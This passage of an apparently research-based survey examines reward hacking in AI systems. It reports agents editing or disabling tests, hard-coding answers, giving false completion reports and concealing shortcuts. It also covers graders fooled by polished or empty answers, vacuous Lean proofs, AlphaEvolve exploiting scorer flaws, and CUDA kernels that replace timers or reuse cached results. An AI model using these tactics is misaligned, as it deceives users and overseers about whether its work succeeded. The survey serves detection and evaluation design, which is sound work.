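These are a vendor's own measurements, and Cursor promotes a private benchmark that avoids the problem, but its own model had the largest drop. *Every Model Cheats* cites another analysis, DeepSWE, which attributed 18–25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-bench Pro to fixes found in the project's history. Cursor's figure was 9%, but that was a share of all runs, not only passes. Cursor also found that agents tried such methods more often when told to keep working without stopping, an instruction that many correction loops give.

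Agents may also try to learn how the scorer works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, their main motive seemed to be to understand their evaluation's scorer.

### Whether the models disclosed the shortcut

A shortcut does less harm if the model tells the user about it. In METR's 2025 report, o3 usually described its methods openly in its code comments and output. When METR asked o3 whether a shortcut it had just planned followed the user's intention, it answered no in 10 out of 10 tries, which makes the shortcut a knowing one by the definition used for the prime-number example. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted.

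Ghosh's models disclosed less while they worked. Sonnet did not mention the special case in any of its 47 cheats, and neither did Opus in any of its 5. Haiku mentioned it in 2 of 3. When Ghosh then asked each model for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know, all 55 reports mentioned the special case.

Sonnet and Opus wrote almost no visible text during these runs, and each run ended as soon as the tests passed, so their earlier silence wasn't necessarily an attempt to hide anything. The request for a report also invited them to disclose the special case. But a user who saw only the passing tests would have had to ask to learn about it, although a single question would have been enough. The study has one author and covers only Claude models and short functions.

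Comparing the test file before and after the work can also miss an edit. In three runs, Sonnet disabled the impossible assertion, ran the tests and restored the assertion in its next step. This could be a harmless way to check whether the rest of the tests pass, and only one of the three runs ended in a cheat.

Telling the model what to do when it can't succeed may help. In a pilot with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, Ghosh used tasks whose tests contradicted each other. When nothing prohibited test edits, the model changed the contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and mentioned the change each time. When the instructions forbade edits and told the model to say if the tests could not all pass, it reported the failure in all 12 runs.

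Models sometimes give false reports of their work. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups small tasks with a tempting shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI each took the shortcut and reported the job as done in two of 12 runs, while most set-ups never did so. METR noted both cheating and concealment of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, based on METR's own observations and incidents that OpenAI had shared. According to R&D World, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the document that describes the model's tested behaviour, acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". A report that admits a shortcut is therefore useful, but one that mentions none doesn't establish that the work was honest.

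### Why stronger models can look both better and worse

In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests, while in *ImpossibleBench*, the more capable models generally cheated more. These results are compatible because the two benchmarks measure different things. A SpecBench task has a correct solution that passes both sets of tests, so a model can reduce its gap by getting better at the work. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* have no such solution, so a model that is better at making tests pass, by whatever means, can only get a worse score.

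The probabilities from the earlier sections show how both results can hold for the same two models. *p* is the chance an attempt is correct, and *a* is the chance a wrong attempt passes the visible tests. Suppose correct attempts always pass and the hidden tests catch every wrong program. The hidden-test gap is then (1 − *p*)*a*. On an impossible task, *p* is zero, so the cheating rate is *a*. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity *a* is the same on both kinds of task.

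| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt is correct (*p*) | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that a wrong attempt passes (*a*) | 10% | 50% |
| Hidden-test gap on ordinary tasks | 7 points | 5 points |
| Cheating rate on impossible tasks | 10% | 50% |

The stronger model has the smaller gap because it rarely writes a wrong program, although its wrong programs pass five times as often as the weaker model's. Iyengar's HumanEval results showed the same pattern.

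The number of tasks with impossible tests determines which model gives a user fewer false passes. On 100 ordinary tasks, the stronger model produces 5 false passes and the weaker one 7. If 10 of the 100 tasks have impossible tests, the stronger model produces about 9.5 and the weaker one 7.3. The stronger model's passes are still more often correct, 90% against 79%, because it solves many more of the ordinary tasks. But a user who switches to it without repairing the impossible tests may end up with more wrong programs in total.

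More capable models don't always cheat more. In the original *ImpossibleBench* results, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Ghosh found that Sonnet 5.5 cheated far more than Opus 5.5, the stronger model. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra had no rule-breaking passes, while GPT-5.6 Sol had ten. A more capable model has more ways to pass an incorrect test, but whether it uses them also depends on how its developer trained it and what the instructions allow.

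## Model graders that reward answers without improvement

Tests can't evaluate an essay or a legal analysis well because there is no single right output to compare it with, so developers often use a model grader instead. The author model writes a draft, the grader scores it against a rubric (a list of criteria) and comments on its weaknesses, and the author model revises it. The loop stops when the score reaches a set threshold or after a fixed number of rounds.

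A grader's verdict can depend on how an answer is worded. Suppose the function from the first section, which treats 2 and every odd number as prime, includes the comment "2 is a special case, since all other primes are odd". The comment is true and makes the code look careful, so a grader might accept the code because of it, even though the function would still fail a test for 9. A grader can also give the same answer different scores on different runs. If the same model writes and grades an answer, it may miss its own mistakes.

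### Essays that scored higher without getting better

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compares a grader's scores with human scores over five rounds of revision. The researchers started with 23 human-written personal essays for college applications. The same model acted as grader and author, with a different prompt for each role. The grader gave written feedback, scores from 1 to 10 on criteria such as grammar, depth, detail and style, and an overall score. The author then used the feedback to rewrite the essay. This produced six versions of each essay, including the original. The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4.

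The researchers used human scores as the ground truth. They hired 23 people with a background in the humanities, who used the same rubric as the grader. Three of them scored each version, and nobody scored two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the grader and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the grader scored the revised essays much higher than people did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the grader's stayed high. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human scores levelled off after one revision or fell in the later rounds. The researchers call this divergence reward hacking, which here doesn't imply the model meant to deceive anyone.

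The researchers also had GPT-3.5 score each version without the earlier drafts and feedback, to check whether it was a poor judge of essays. These scores stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 therefore inflated its scores only inside the loop, despite using the same rubric, which supports Anthropic's advice to leave the final check to a verifier with a fresh context.

The researchers also varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds. The scores clearly diverged when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and diverged more with three than with one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Sharing the same history seems to have mattered more than its length. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

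The divergence was smaller with GPT-4. Human scores lagged behind the grader's in the middle rounds but rose again later. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Two sample runs in the paper show what the loop rewarded. In one, GPT-3.5 revised an essay about leading a school choral-speaking team. The grader gave the essay 5 for detail and asked for vivid sensory descriptions. The first revision mostly changed the wording, for example from "Muddy water clung to my pants as I made each step" to "Each step splashed muddy water onto my pants". It added no new events, but the detail score rose to 8 and the grader praised the sensory descriptions. Two rounds later, GPT-3.5 returned the essay apparently unchanged, and the detail score fell from 9 to 7.

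In the other run, GPT-4 revised an essay about happiness, and the grader twice asked for personal examples. The author model added a story about a difficult semester in college and, in the next round, one about a lawyer friend called Lisa. The original essay mentioned neither, and the model knew nothing else about the applicant, so it must have invented both. After the first story, the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The rubric had no criterion for truth, although in a real application these stories would be false statements about the applicant's life.

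Both models are long obsolete, but *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) found a similar pattern in literary translation, using a simple request to improve the text instead of a grader's scores. Human evaluators found that revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did little to make the translations more faithful to the original meaning. The revisions were still worthwhile, but a grader that gave most weight to fluency would overstate the improvement.

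### When the loop rewrites the agent's instructions

Also in 2024, Alexander Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt studied harmful side effects in *Feedback loops with language models drive in-context reward hacking*. They describe an experiment in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement from a simulated audience, and the tweets also became more toxic. Unlike the grader in the essay study, which measured quality wrongly, the engagement score could be accurate and the loop would still do harm, because the score left out toxicity.

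Both loops refine an output, so a bad revision affects one essay or one tweet. A loop can also refine a policy, meaning the instructions or habits an agent applies to every later task. A grader's mistake can then affect all the agent's future work.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running policy-refinement loops with models released in 2026. In one case, an agent reviewed contracts, and a grader checked whether its explanations matched those of human reviewers. A second model rewrote the agent's instructions to raise the pass rate, and had the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of terms that the grader favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

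In another case, a data error had labeled a contract acceptable even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the grader followed the wrong label and counted the report as a mistake. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. A loop that refined outputs instead of instructions would have damaged only one review.

Wahi's report has a single author and uses sets of only 9 to 100 cases, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

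### Where the leniency comes from

Graders tend to favour long answers and a polished style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers still scored high when matched with unrelated questions. Polished style can also hide serious faults in code. In one of Wahi's examples, a program never released the memory it reserved, so it would crash under sustained load. The grader praised its conventional style and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. An author model that revises against such a grader can raise its score by adding text or tidying names.

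Graders also favour answers from their own model. Ansari and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. All eight models showed this bias, and it appeared both with and without a rubric. The study compares models with each other rather than with doctors, so it doesn't show how often the favoured answers were wrong.

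*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured the bias by asking models whether programs would pass particular hidden tests from LiveCodeBench, then comparing their verdicts with the real results. When a program failed a test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.78 times as likely to miss the failure if it had written the program itself. For GPT-5, the ratio was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio is so large partly because it rarely missed failures in other models' programs. It may also have trouble recognizing, when grading, the same kinds of mistakes it makes when writing programs.

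Even a modest bias toward a grader's own answers lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer, 20% of other models' wrong answers and 30% of its own wrong answers. If the model writing the answers is right 30% of the time, 68% of the accepted answers are correct when a different model grades them, and 59% when the model grades its own. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among models from five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

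Model graders can also be too lenient when they credit work that an agent only claims to have done. In τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, an agent may politely confirm a booking that failed. The benchmark determines the true outcome by comparing the final database with the correct one. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a small model grade transcripts of its own runs without access to the database. The model passed 17.3% of the failed runs with a general rubric and 11.5% with a rubric developed from runs whose outcomes were known. This difference comes from only three runs, so it could be due to chance.

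A vague rubric leaves the grader to decide what counts as good. In *RubricWorld*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a better rubric helps by revising the rubric while keeping the same grader. Their method learned from earlier edits which changes corrected scores and which made them worse. On a set of student essays, it raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 18.2% to 46.7%. The best competing method reached 24.1%, so rewriting a rubric may achieve little. Even the best rubric left more than half of the scores wrong.

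Wahi revised a rubric for grading code quality over four rounds, tightening definitions and adding rules, but agreement with the reference scores never rose above the original 46.3%. Agreement then rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when the grader had to write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged. Wahi attributes this to graders writing reasons to justify a score they have already given. The gain amounts to five of 54 code folders, though, and a model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

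### The same answer, a different score

Graders can also err by being too harsh. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, the harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Yet all 12 models agreed about equally well with human raters on which essays were better, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who checked only the correlation would miss the difference in harshness, which could make a loop with a fixed pass mark stop after one round or never stop.

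Moving to a newer version of a model shifted scores by up to 133 points, so a pass mark may need adjusting after an update. Scoring repeatedly with the same model made the result more stable but no more accurate. Comparing the grader's scores with human scores on 30 to 100 essays and correcting for the difference worked better. In the worst case, this lowered the rate of false fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. This correction couldn't remove a grader's disagreements with people about particular essays.

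A score from an earlier round can also influence the next one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, chosen at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.7 points, and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. Warning the models to disregard the earlier score didn't reduce the overall effect.

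The history raised the grader's scores in the essay study but lowered them here. The essay grader's history contained its own advice and drafts that followed it, while the history here contained only a failing score. Showing the grader only the current draft would avoid the problem in both cases, but the grader couldn't then check whether the author had dealt with earlier criticism.

### Answers without any content

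In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a failed training run in which the model began to write very short texts that contained no solution, and its grader accepted them. The researchers then gave ten such texts to a range of graders as answers to five sets of questions in mathematics and general reasoning. The graders also received the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it.

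| Grader | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one empty answer on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained 7B grader | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last row shows the effect of retraining. The researchers added 20,000 solution openings that stopped before any real work, all marked as wrong, to 160,000 graded answers. A small model trained on this data accepted almost no empty answers, and its verdicts on ordinary answers still agreed closely with human verdicts.

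Changes to the prompt were less reliable. Showing the grader only the response and the correct answer, without the question, reduced Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one of the general reasoning sets. Having the grader reason step by step five times and take a majority vote lowered the same model's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

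These graders are at least a year old, and newer ones may reject such answers. Developers can check by giving their grader empty answers before using it in a loop.

### What graders do well

The same graders performed well on ordinary answers. On VerifyBench, a set of responses that people had checked against reference answers, o1 gave the right verdict 95.7% of the time, GPT-4o 94.2%, and a rule-based checker 67.0%. The model graders probably did better partly because they can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "one half" instead of 0.5.

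GPT-4o can judge 94% of ordinary answers correctly and still accept some kinds of empty answer more than half the time, because ordinary answers are rarely empty in these ways. A loop that keeps whatever scores well may drift towards these empty answers. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore good evidence that it will judge a first attempt correctly, but weaker evidence that it will correctly judge an answer the model has revised many times to raise its score.

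A reference answer gives the grader something definite to compare with, but it can cause false rejections. *From Harm to Help* (2025) notes that comparison with a single reference can penalise correct answers that use different wording or a different approach. In one of Wahi's cases, the agent and the human reviewer agreed that a contract clause was invalid, but the grader failed the agent because its explanation lacked a particular phrase.

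Graders can also stop a loop before further revision does harm. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model that kept revising without a grader produced longer and longer answers. In one example, the ninth answer beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. When a grader compared successive versions, the loop ended once revision stopped helping.

Unlike a test of outputs, a grader can examine an answer's reasoning. This matters when the visible examples fit more than one rule, as in ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) argues that a good grader should reward rules that carry over to new cases, not just fluent explanations or a fit to the examples. Wahi similarly kept a grader to judge whether a proposed instruction was general or merely encoded a training case.

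It is less certain how well graders do this. Another program in Wahi's study contained passwords in its source code and silently discarded every error. The grader read the faulty error handling, which most tests would never have run, but counted it as a strength. It called the error handling defensive and gave the program 4 out of 5.

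## Proof checkers, numerical scorers and speed tests

Polished wording can raise a model grader's score, but it has no effect on a proof checker, a scoring formula, or a timer. These checks are stricter, and proof checkers are the strictest. Each can still accept output that isn't what the user wanted.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program checks every step of a proof. Unlike a set of tests, a Lean theorem about all whole numbers covers every one of them. Unless Lean has a bug, a thousand attempts don't make a wrong proof more likely to pass.

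This guarantee covers only the formal statement. Someone has to translate the user's problem into Lean first, and Lean can't check that the translation matches the original. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the core program as a trust boundary. People have to use other means to check the translation that comes before it and the software that collects the results afterwards.

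The same limit applies to proofs about programs. Suppose the formal specification of `is_prime` requires only that the number is prime whenever the function returns True. A function that always returns False meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does.

### A theorem with impossible assumptions

Suppose a user wants to know whether this claim is true: if n is a whole number, zero or more, and n − 5 is negative, then n² is less than 16. It is false, because 4 − 5 is negative and 4² is exactly 16. But a model could translate the claim into Lean and prove it:

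```lean
theorem small_square (n : ℕ) (h : n - 5 < 0) : n ^ 2 < 16 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
```

The first line declares n as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) and assumes, under the name h, that n − 5 is below zero. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 4 − 5 is 0. No natural number is below zero, so the assumption is contradictory, and the second line uses that contradiction as the whole proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same second line would also prove that n² equals 1,000.

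Lean's result is correct, because no n satisfies the assumption and the theorem is therefore vacuously true. The user can repair the statement by declaring n as an integer and adding the assumption that it is at least zero. The repaired theorem cannot be proved, because 4 is a counterexample. A simple precaution is to ask for one example that satisfies all the assumptions before anyone tries to prove the theorem.

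Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a flawed formal statement in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. It was meant to make N the smallest period of W, so it assumed that no smaller number was a period. But 0 is a period of anything under the formal definition, so the assumptions could never hold and the theorem had a trivial proof.

### How often formal statements are wrong

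Such errors are common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems. Most of the problems were also simpler than the originals.

Expert review reduces the error rate, but not to zero. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main results of 50 research papers by hand. Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed every statement. The team then used two language models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to search for remaining errors. They found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations (22%) and corrected them before release.

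In another seven cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem contains the logarithm of a quantity that the paper never requires to be at least 2. If the quantity is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the inequality fails. A mathematician would ignore that case, but a literal translation into Lean would be false and therefore impossible to prove.

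Browning and colleagues also report that by October 2026 FormalConjectures, a collection of mostly open problems, contained 3,604 statements and had accepted 511 corrections of mistranslations, or about one for every seven statements. Some statements may have needed several corrections, and others may still be wrong.

Formal specifications of programs have similar faults. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) classified the errors in specifications that a model generated for 80 problems. Features of Lean such as the truncated subtraction above affected 48 of them, and 21 were based on a wrong interpretation of the task.

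A wrong statement can make a model's pass rate too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 flawed statements that were impossible to prove and corrected them by hand. Two small proving models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Pass rates fell when the researchers tested models on a corrected version of another benchmark, ProofNet, because some of the original statements had been too easy.

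Statements that are too easy to prove account for a larger share of accepted proofs when the other statements are hard. Suppose that 10 of 100 statements have contradictory assumptions and a model proves all 10 at once. If it also proves 20% of the 90 sound statements, 10 of its 28 accepted proofs (36%) are worthless. If it proves only 2% of the sound ones, about 85% are worthless. More attempts lower this share, because the model has already proved all the faulty statements and any further proofs are real. A quick proof of a hard problem is therefore a warning sign with a proof checker, whereas with unit tests a late pass is more suspicious than an early one.

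According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, an AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version of Problem 124, from the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that was weaker than the question Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the error in the formal version until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Similarly, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* reports that Claude's attempts to write proofs sometimes exposed faults in program specifications that an automatic equivalence check had missed.

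### Proofs that rest on unproved assumptions

Lean also lets a user declare an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Mathematics needs some axioms, but a model could declare the statement it has to prove as one. The placeholder `sorry`, which people write where a proof is still missing, has a similar effect because later proofs can cite the unproved statement as fact. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five benchmarks and their variants and confirmed 398 faults. About half were unproved axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench.

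These are easy to check for. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a proof depends on, which a reviewer can compare with the few that mathematicians normally accept. The tool comparator does this automatically and also blocks `native_decide`, a command that relies on Lean's much larger compiler as well as its small core. For unsolved problems, the researchers recommend replacing `sorry` with `proof_wanted`, which displays a statement without letting other proofs use it.

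The software around a proof checker's core can still fail. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug in the `apply?` command could make Lean report success although no theorem had gone through the normal check. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Comparator doesn't protect against every fault of this kind, so the researchers also advise using a corrected version of Lean.

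### AlphaEvolve and its scoring code

Some mathematical problems ask for an object that makes a number as large or as small as possible, such as the densest arrangement of spheres. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write programs that search for such objects. A scorer runs each program and gives it a number, and the model revises some of the better ones. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several, but the researchers also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the scorer.

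The clearest case was the first problem they tried. AlphaEvolve had to propose a function f, and the scorer computed

score = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

The numerator measures the overlap between f and a copy of itself shifted by t, at the shift where the overlap is smallest. Mathematicians had proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

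The scorer had to estimate the integrals numerically, and an irregular function can make the estimate badly wrong. For example, suppose a program estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at ten points. A function that is 1 within 0.001 of each of those points and 0 everywhere else has an area of 0.02, but the program's estimate is 1. A search that keeps whatever scores best will move towards functions like this one.

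The researchers did not rerun this problem with a better scorer, but they write that they would now allow only step functions, which are constant over intervals of a fixed width. That would remove the flaw, because the area under a step function is a simple sum. The overlap also changes linearly between shifts that are multiples of the step width, so a scorer can find the true minimum by checking a finite list of shifts. On related problems where they used step functions, AlphaEvolve still improved the known bounds. On one, where lower is better, it reduced the bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032. The restriction therefore left room for progress on those problems, although these results don't compare the same problem before and after the restriction.

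Rounding is another source of error. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0 instead of 1. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast scorer they describe as "leaky", which used ordinary rounded numbers, and a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related sphere-packing problem, they needed exact fractions and extra digits to define the scorer at all.

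Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors, but a scorer that checks only certain points can still miss errors between them. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the scorer checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.55)² − 0.001 is positive at all eleven points but negative at 0.55, so the scorer would accept it even if it computed the eleven values exactly.

A loop can use a fast scorer during the search and a stricter one on the final result. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. Because the scorer used rounded numbers, it could only show that any overlaps were extremely small. The researchers then confirmed the record by proving that an exact arrangement exists close to the approximate one. For another problem, about spreading points evenly on a sphere, they accepted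 any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸ and left the proof to future work, so those results are strong candidates that remain unproven.

An unexpected result can also come from the researchers' own mistake. In one problem, they expected AlphaEvolve to find polynomials that ruled out every pair of constants outside a certain region. It could not rule out some pairs, and the polynomials it found led the researchers to realise they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions.

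Later work with AlphaEvolve has had the same problems. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests or a faulty scorer. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that the search tends to stall or exploit loopholes unless the score rises smoothly as an attempt gets closer to correct.

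### Speed tests for graphics processors

A speed test measures how much faster a new program runs than a reference program that does the same job. It also needs a correctness check, because otherwise a program that does nothing would score well. Much of this work concerns kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors and are often written in Nvidia's language CUDA.

In February 2025, Sakana AI published *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). It presented a system of language models that translates code from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into CUDA and then optimises it. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not confirm the claimed speed-ups.

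Within days, Sakana acknowledged that "the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. According to the longer extract in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), the company apologised, promised a revised paper, and credited readers who had tested the kernels. It also said it had made the evaluation more robust and that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

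*Kevin* (2025) describes a similar memory flaw in KernelBench, a popular benchmark. According to *CudaForge* (2025), the benchmark's three main levels contain 250 tasks, each with a reference program in PyTorch. KernelBench ran the reference program first and then the new kernel, which could receive the same block of memory for its output. If the kernel computed only the first tenth of the answer, the rest of the block could still hold the reference program's correct values, and the kernel would pass. *Kevin* fixed this by running the new kernel first.

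KernelBench's timer was also flawed because it did not cover all of a graphics processor's queues of work, called streams. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model in training learned to create extra streams, and the timer recorded an 18-fold speed-up although the code ran no faster.

Newer benchmarks screen for such tricks. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) used runtime checks and a language-model review, and rejected 589 agent submissions, 14.5% of the total.

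| What the submission did | Rejected | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Put work on a stream that the timer did not cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored correct results during the correctness check and reused them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other exploits | 29 | 0.7% |

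These are only the exploits that the checks caught, so the true share could be higher. Replacing the timing functions is tampering, like the agents' changes to tests in ordinary coding work.

Physical limits can expose some false speed-ups. Suppose a kernel adds two one-gigabyte lists of numbers and writes the result to a third. It has to move three gigabytes, which takes at least a millisecond on a processor whose memory can move three terabytes per second. A recorded time of 0.1 milliseconds would point to a faulty measurement, much as a score above 0.411 did for AlphaEvolve. But if the reference program is slow, an 18-fold speed-up may be physically possible, so this check would not catch a false one.

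*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests each kernel inside a complete AI system. The timer covers the work on every stream, and stale results soon make the model's output wrong. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) uses hidden tests with altered inputs. It gives models only one attempt at each kernel and warns that letting them revise with feedback from these tests would risk overfitting.

### What a person still has to check

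As a check becomes stricter, it makes fewer errors, and a larger share of the remaining errors come from a mismatch between what it measures and what the user wants. Proof checkers are the furthest along. With a current version of Lean and a normal list of axioms, almost all the remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what the user meant to prove. Speed tests are the least far along, because people are still finding faults in their timers and correctness checks. Fixing those faults would still leave open what the user wants. For example, a kernel that uses lower-precision numbers is a real improvement only for users who don't need full precision, so the benchmark's rules have to specify whether lower precision is allowed.

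The results of a numerical search are often the easiest to audit, because an auditor can check the final object without knowing how the program found it. For the 593 spheres, a short program can calculate the distance between the spheres in each of the 175,528 pairs. The auditor also has to confirm that the formula matches the problem and that rounding doesn't affect the answer. Auditing is harder when the object is a function and the condition applies to infinitely many points.

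A reviewer can skip a formal proof and read only the statement and the definitions it uses. One careful audit of a statement is enough for any number of attempts to prove it. The audit takes expertise, and an expert review had already missed the 11 errors in the *Annals* translations. Models can help, though older ones raised many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on problems with known faults, it found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

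Speed claims take the most work to audit. The result depends on the processor, the size of the inputs and the software around the kernel, so a reviewer has to run the code again under realistic conditions. *Kevin* found that many KernelBench inputs were so small that starting the kernel took up a significant part of the measured time, so the measured time is a poor guide to a kernel's speed on a large job. A submitted kernel also runs on the same machine as the timer and can interfere with it, so the reviewer has to inspect every new submission as well as the benchmark.

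## Catching false passes and strengthening the check

Inspecting every submission by hand uses up most of the time that an automatic check was meant to save. Developers can instead run a second automatic check on submissions that passed the first, or improve the tests so that fewer wrong solutions pass.

### Flagging suspicious passes

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested three ways of detecting reward hacking and compared each with human review. They gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, the test cases and the script that ran them, and could edit all four. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. After the agent finished, they ran these hidden tests, checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files, and asked a model grader to classify the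 final program.

The grader could label a program as legitimate, a reward hack or a heuristic. Reward hacks included hard-coded answers and tampering with the tests. A heuristic is a partial solution, such as one that solves small inputs correctly and returns 0 for all large ones.

On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as grader raised one false alarm on the programs by Codex and Claude Code and missed no reward hack that the researchers knew of. The hidden tests added little. Across all the problems, 14 programs by three agents passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Human review found that 7 were reward hacks, 3 were heuristics, and 4 were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristics also passed every hidden test, although they didn't solve their problems in general. Edit detection mostly caught Gemini CLI deleting the test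 script after its correct program had passed, apparently to tidy up.

However, a hidden test checks whether code works, while a grader looks for reward hacks. The four honest attempts are false alarms for a researcher counting reward hacks, but they are still false passes for a user who wants working code. That user would therefore keep the hidden tests even if a grader caught every hack.

The evidence for the grader is also limited, with 12 confirmed cases among 308 programs. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs but only spot-checked the rest, so they could have missed hacks that none of the three methods flagged. On the nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, GPT-5 made two errors in each direction.

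*ImpossibleBench* avoids this uncertainty about missed cases, because any pass on an impossible task breaks the specification. The paper used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to flag cheating in transcripts of passing attempts. They caught 86–89% of cheats on the short LiveCodeBench tasks. On the multi-file SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. Opus 4 missed the Django patch that gave priority to the outdated `db` setting, because it accepted the agent's explanation.

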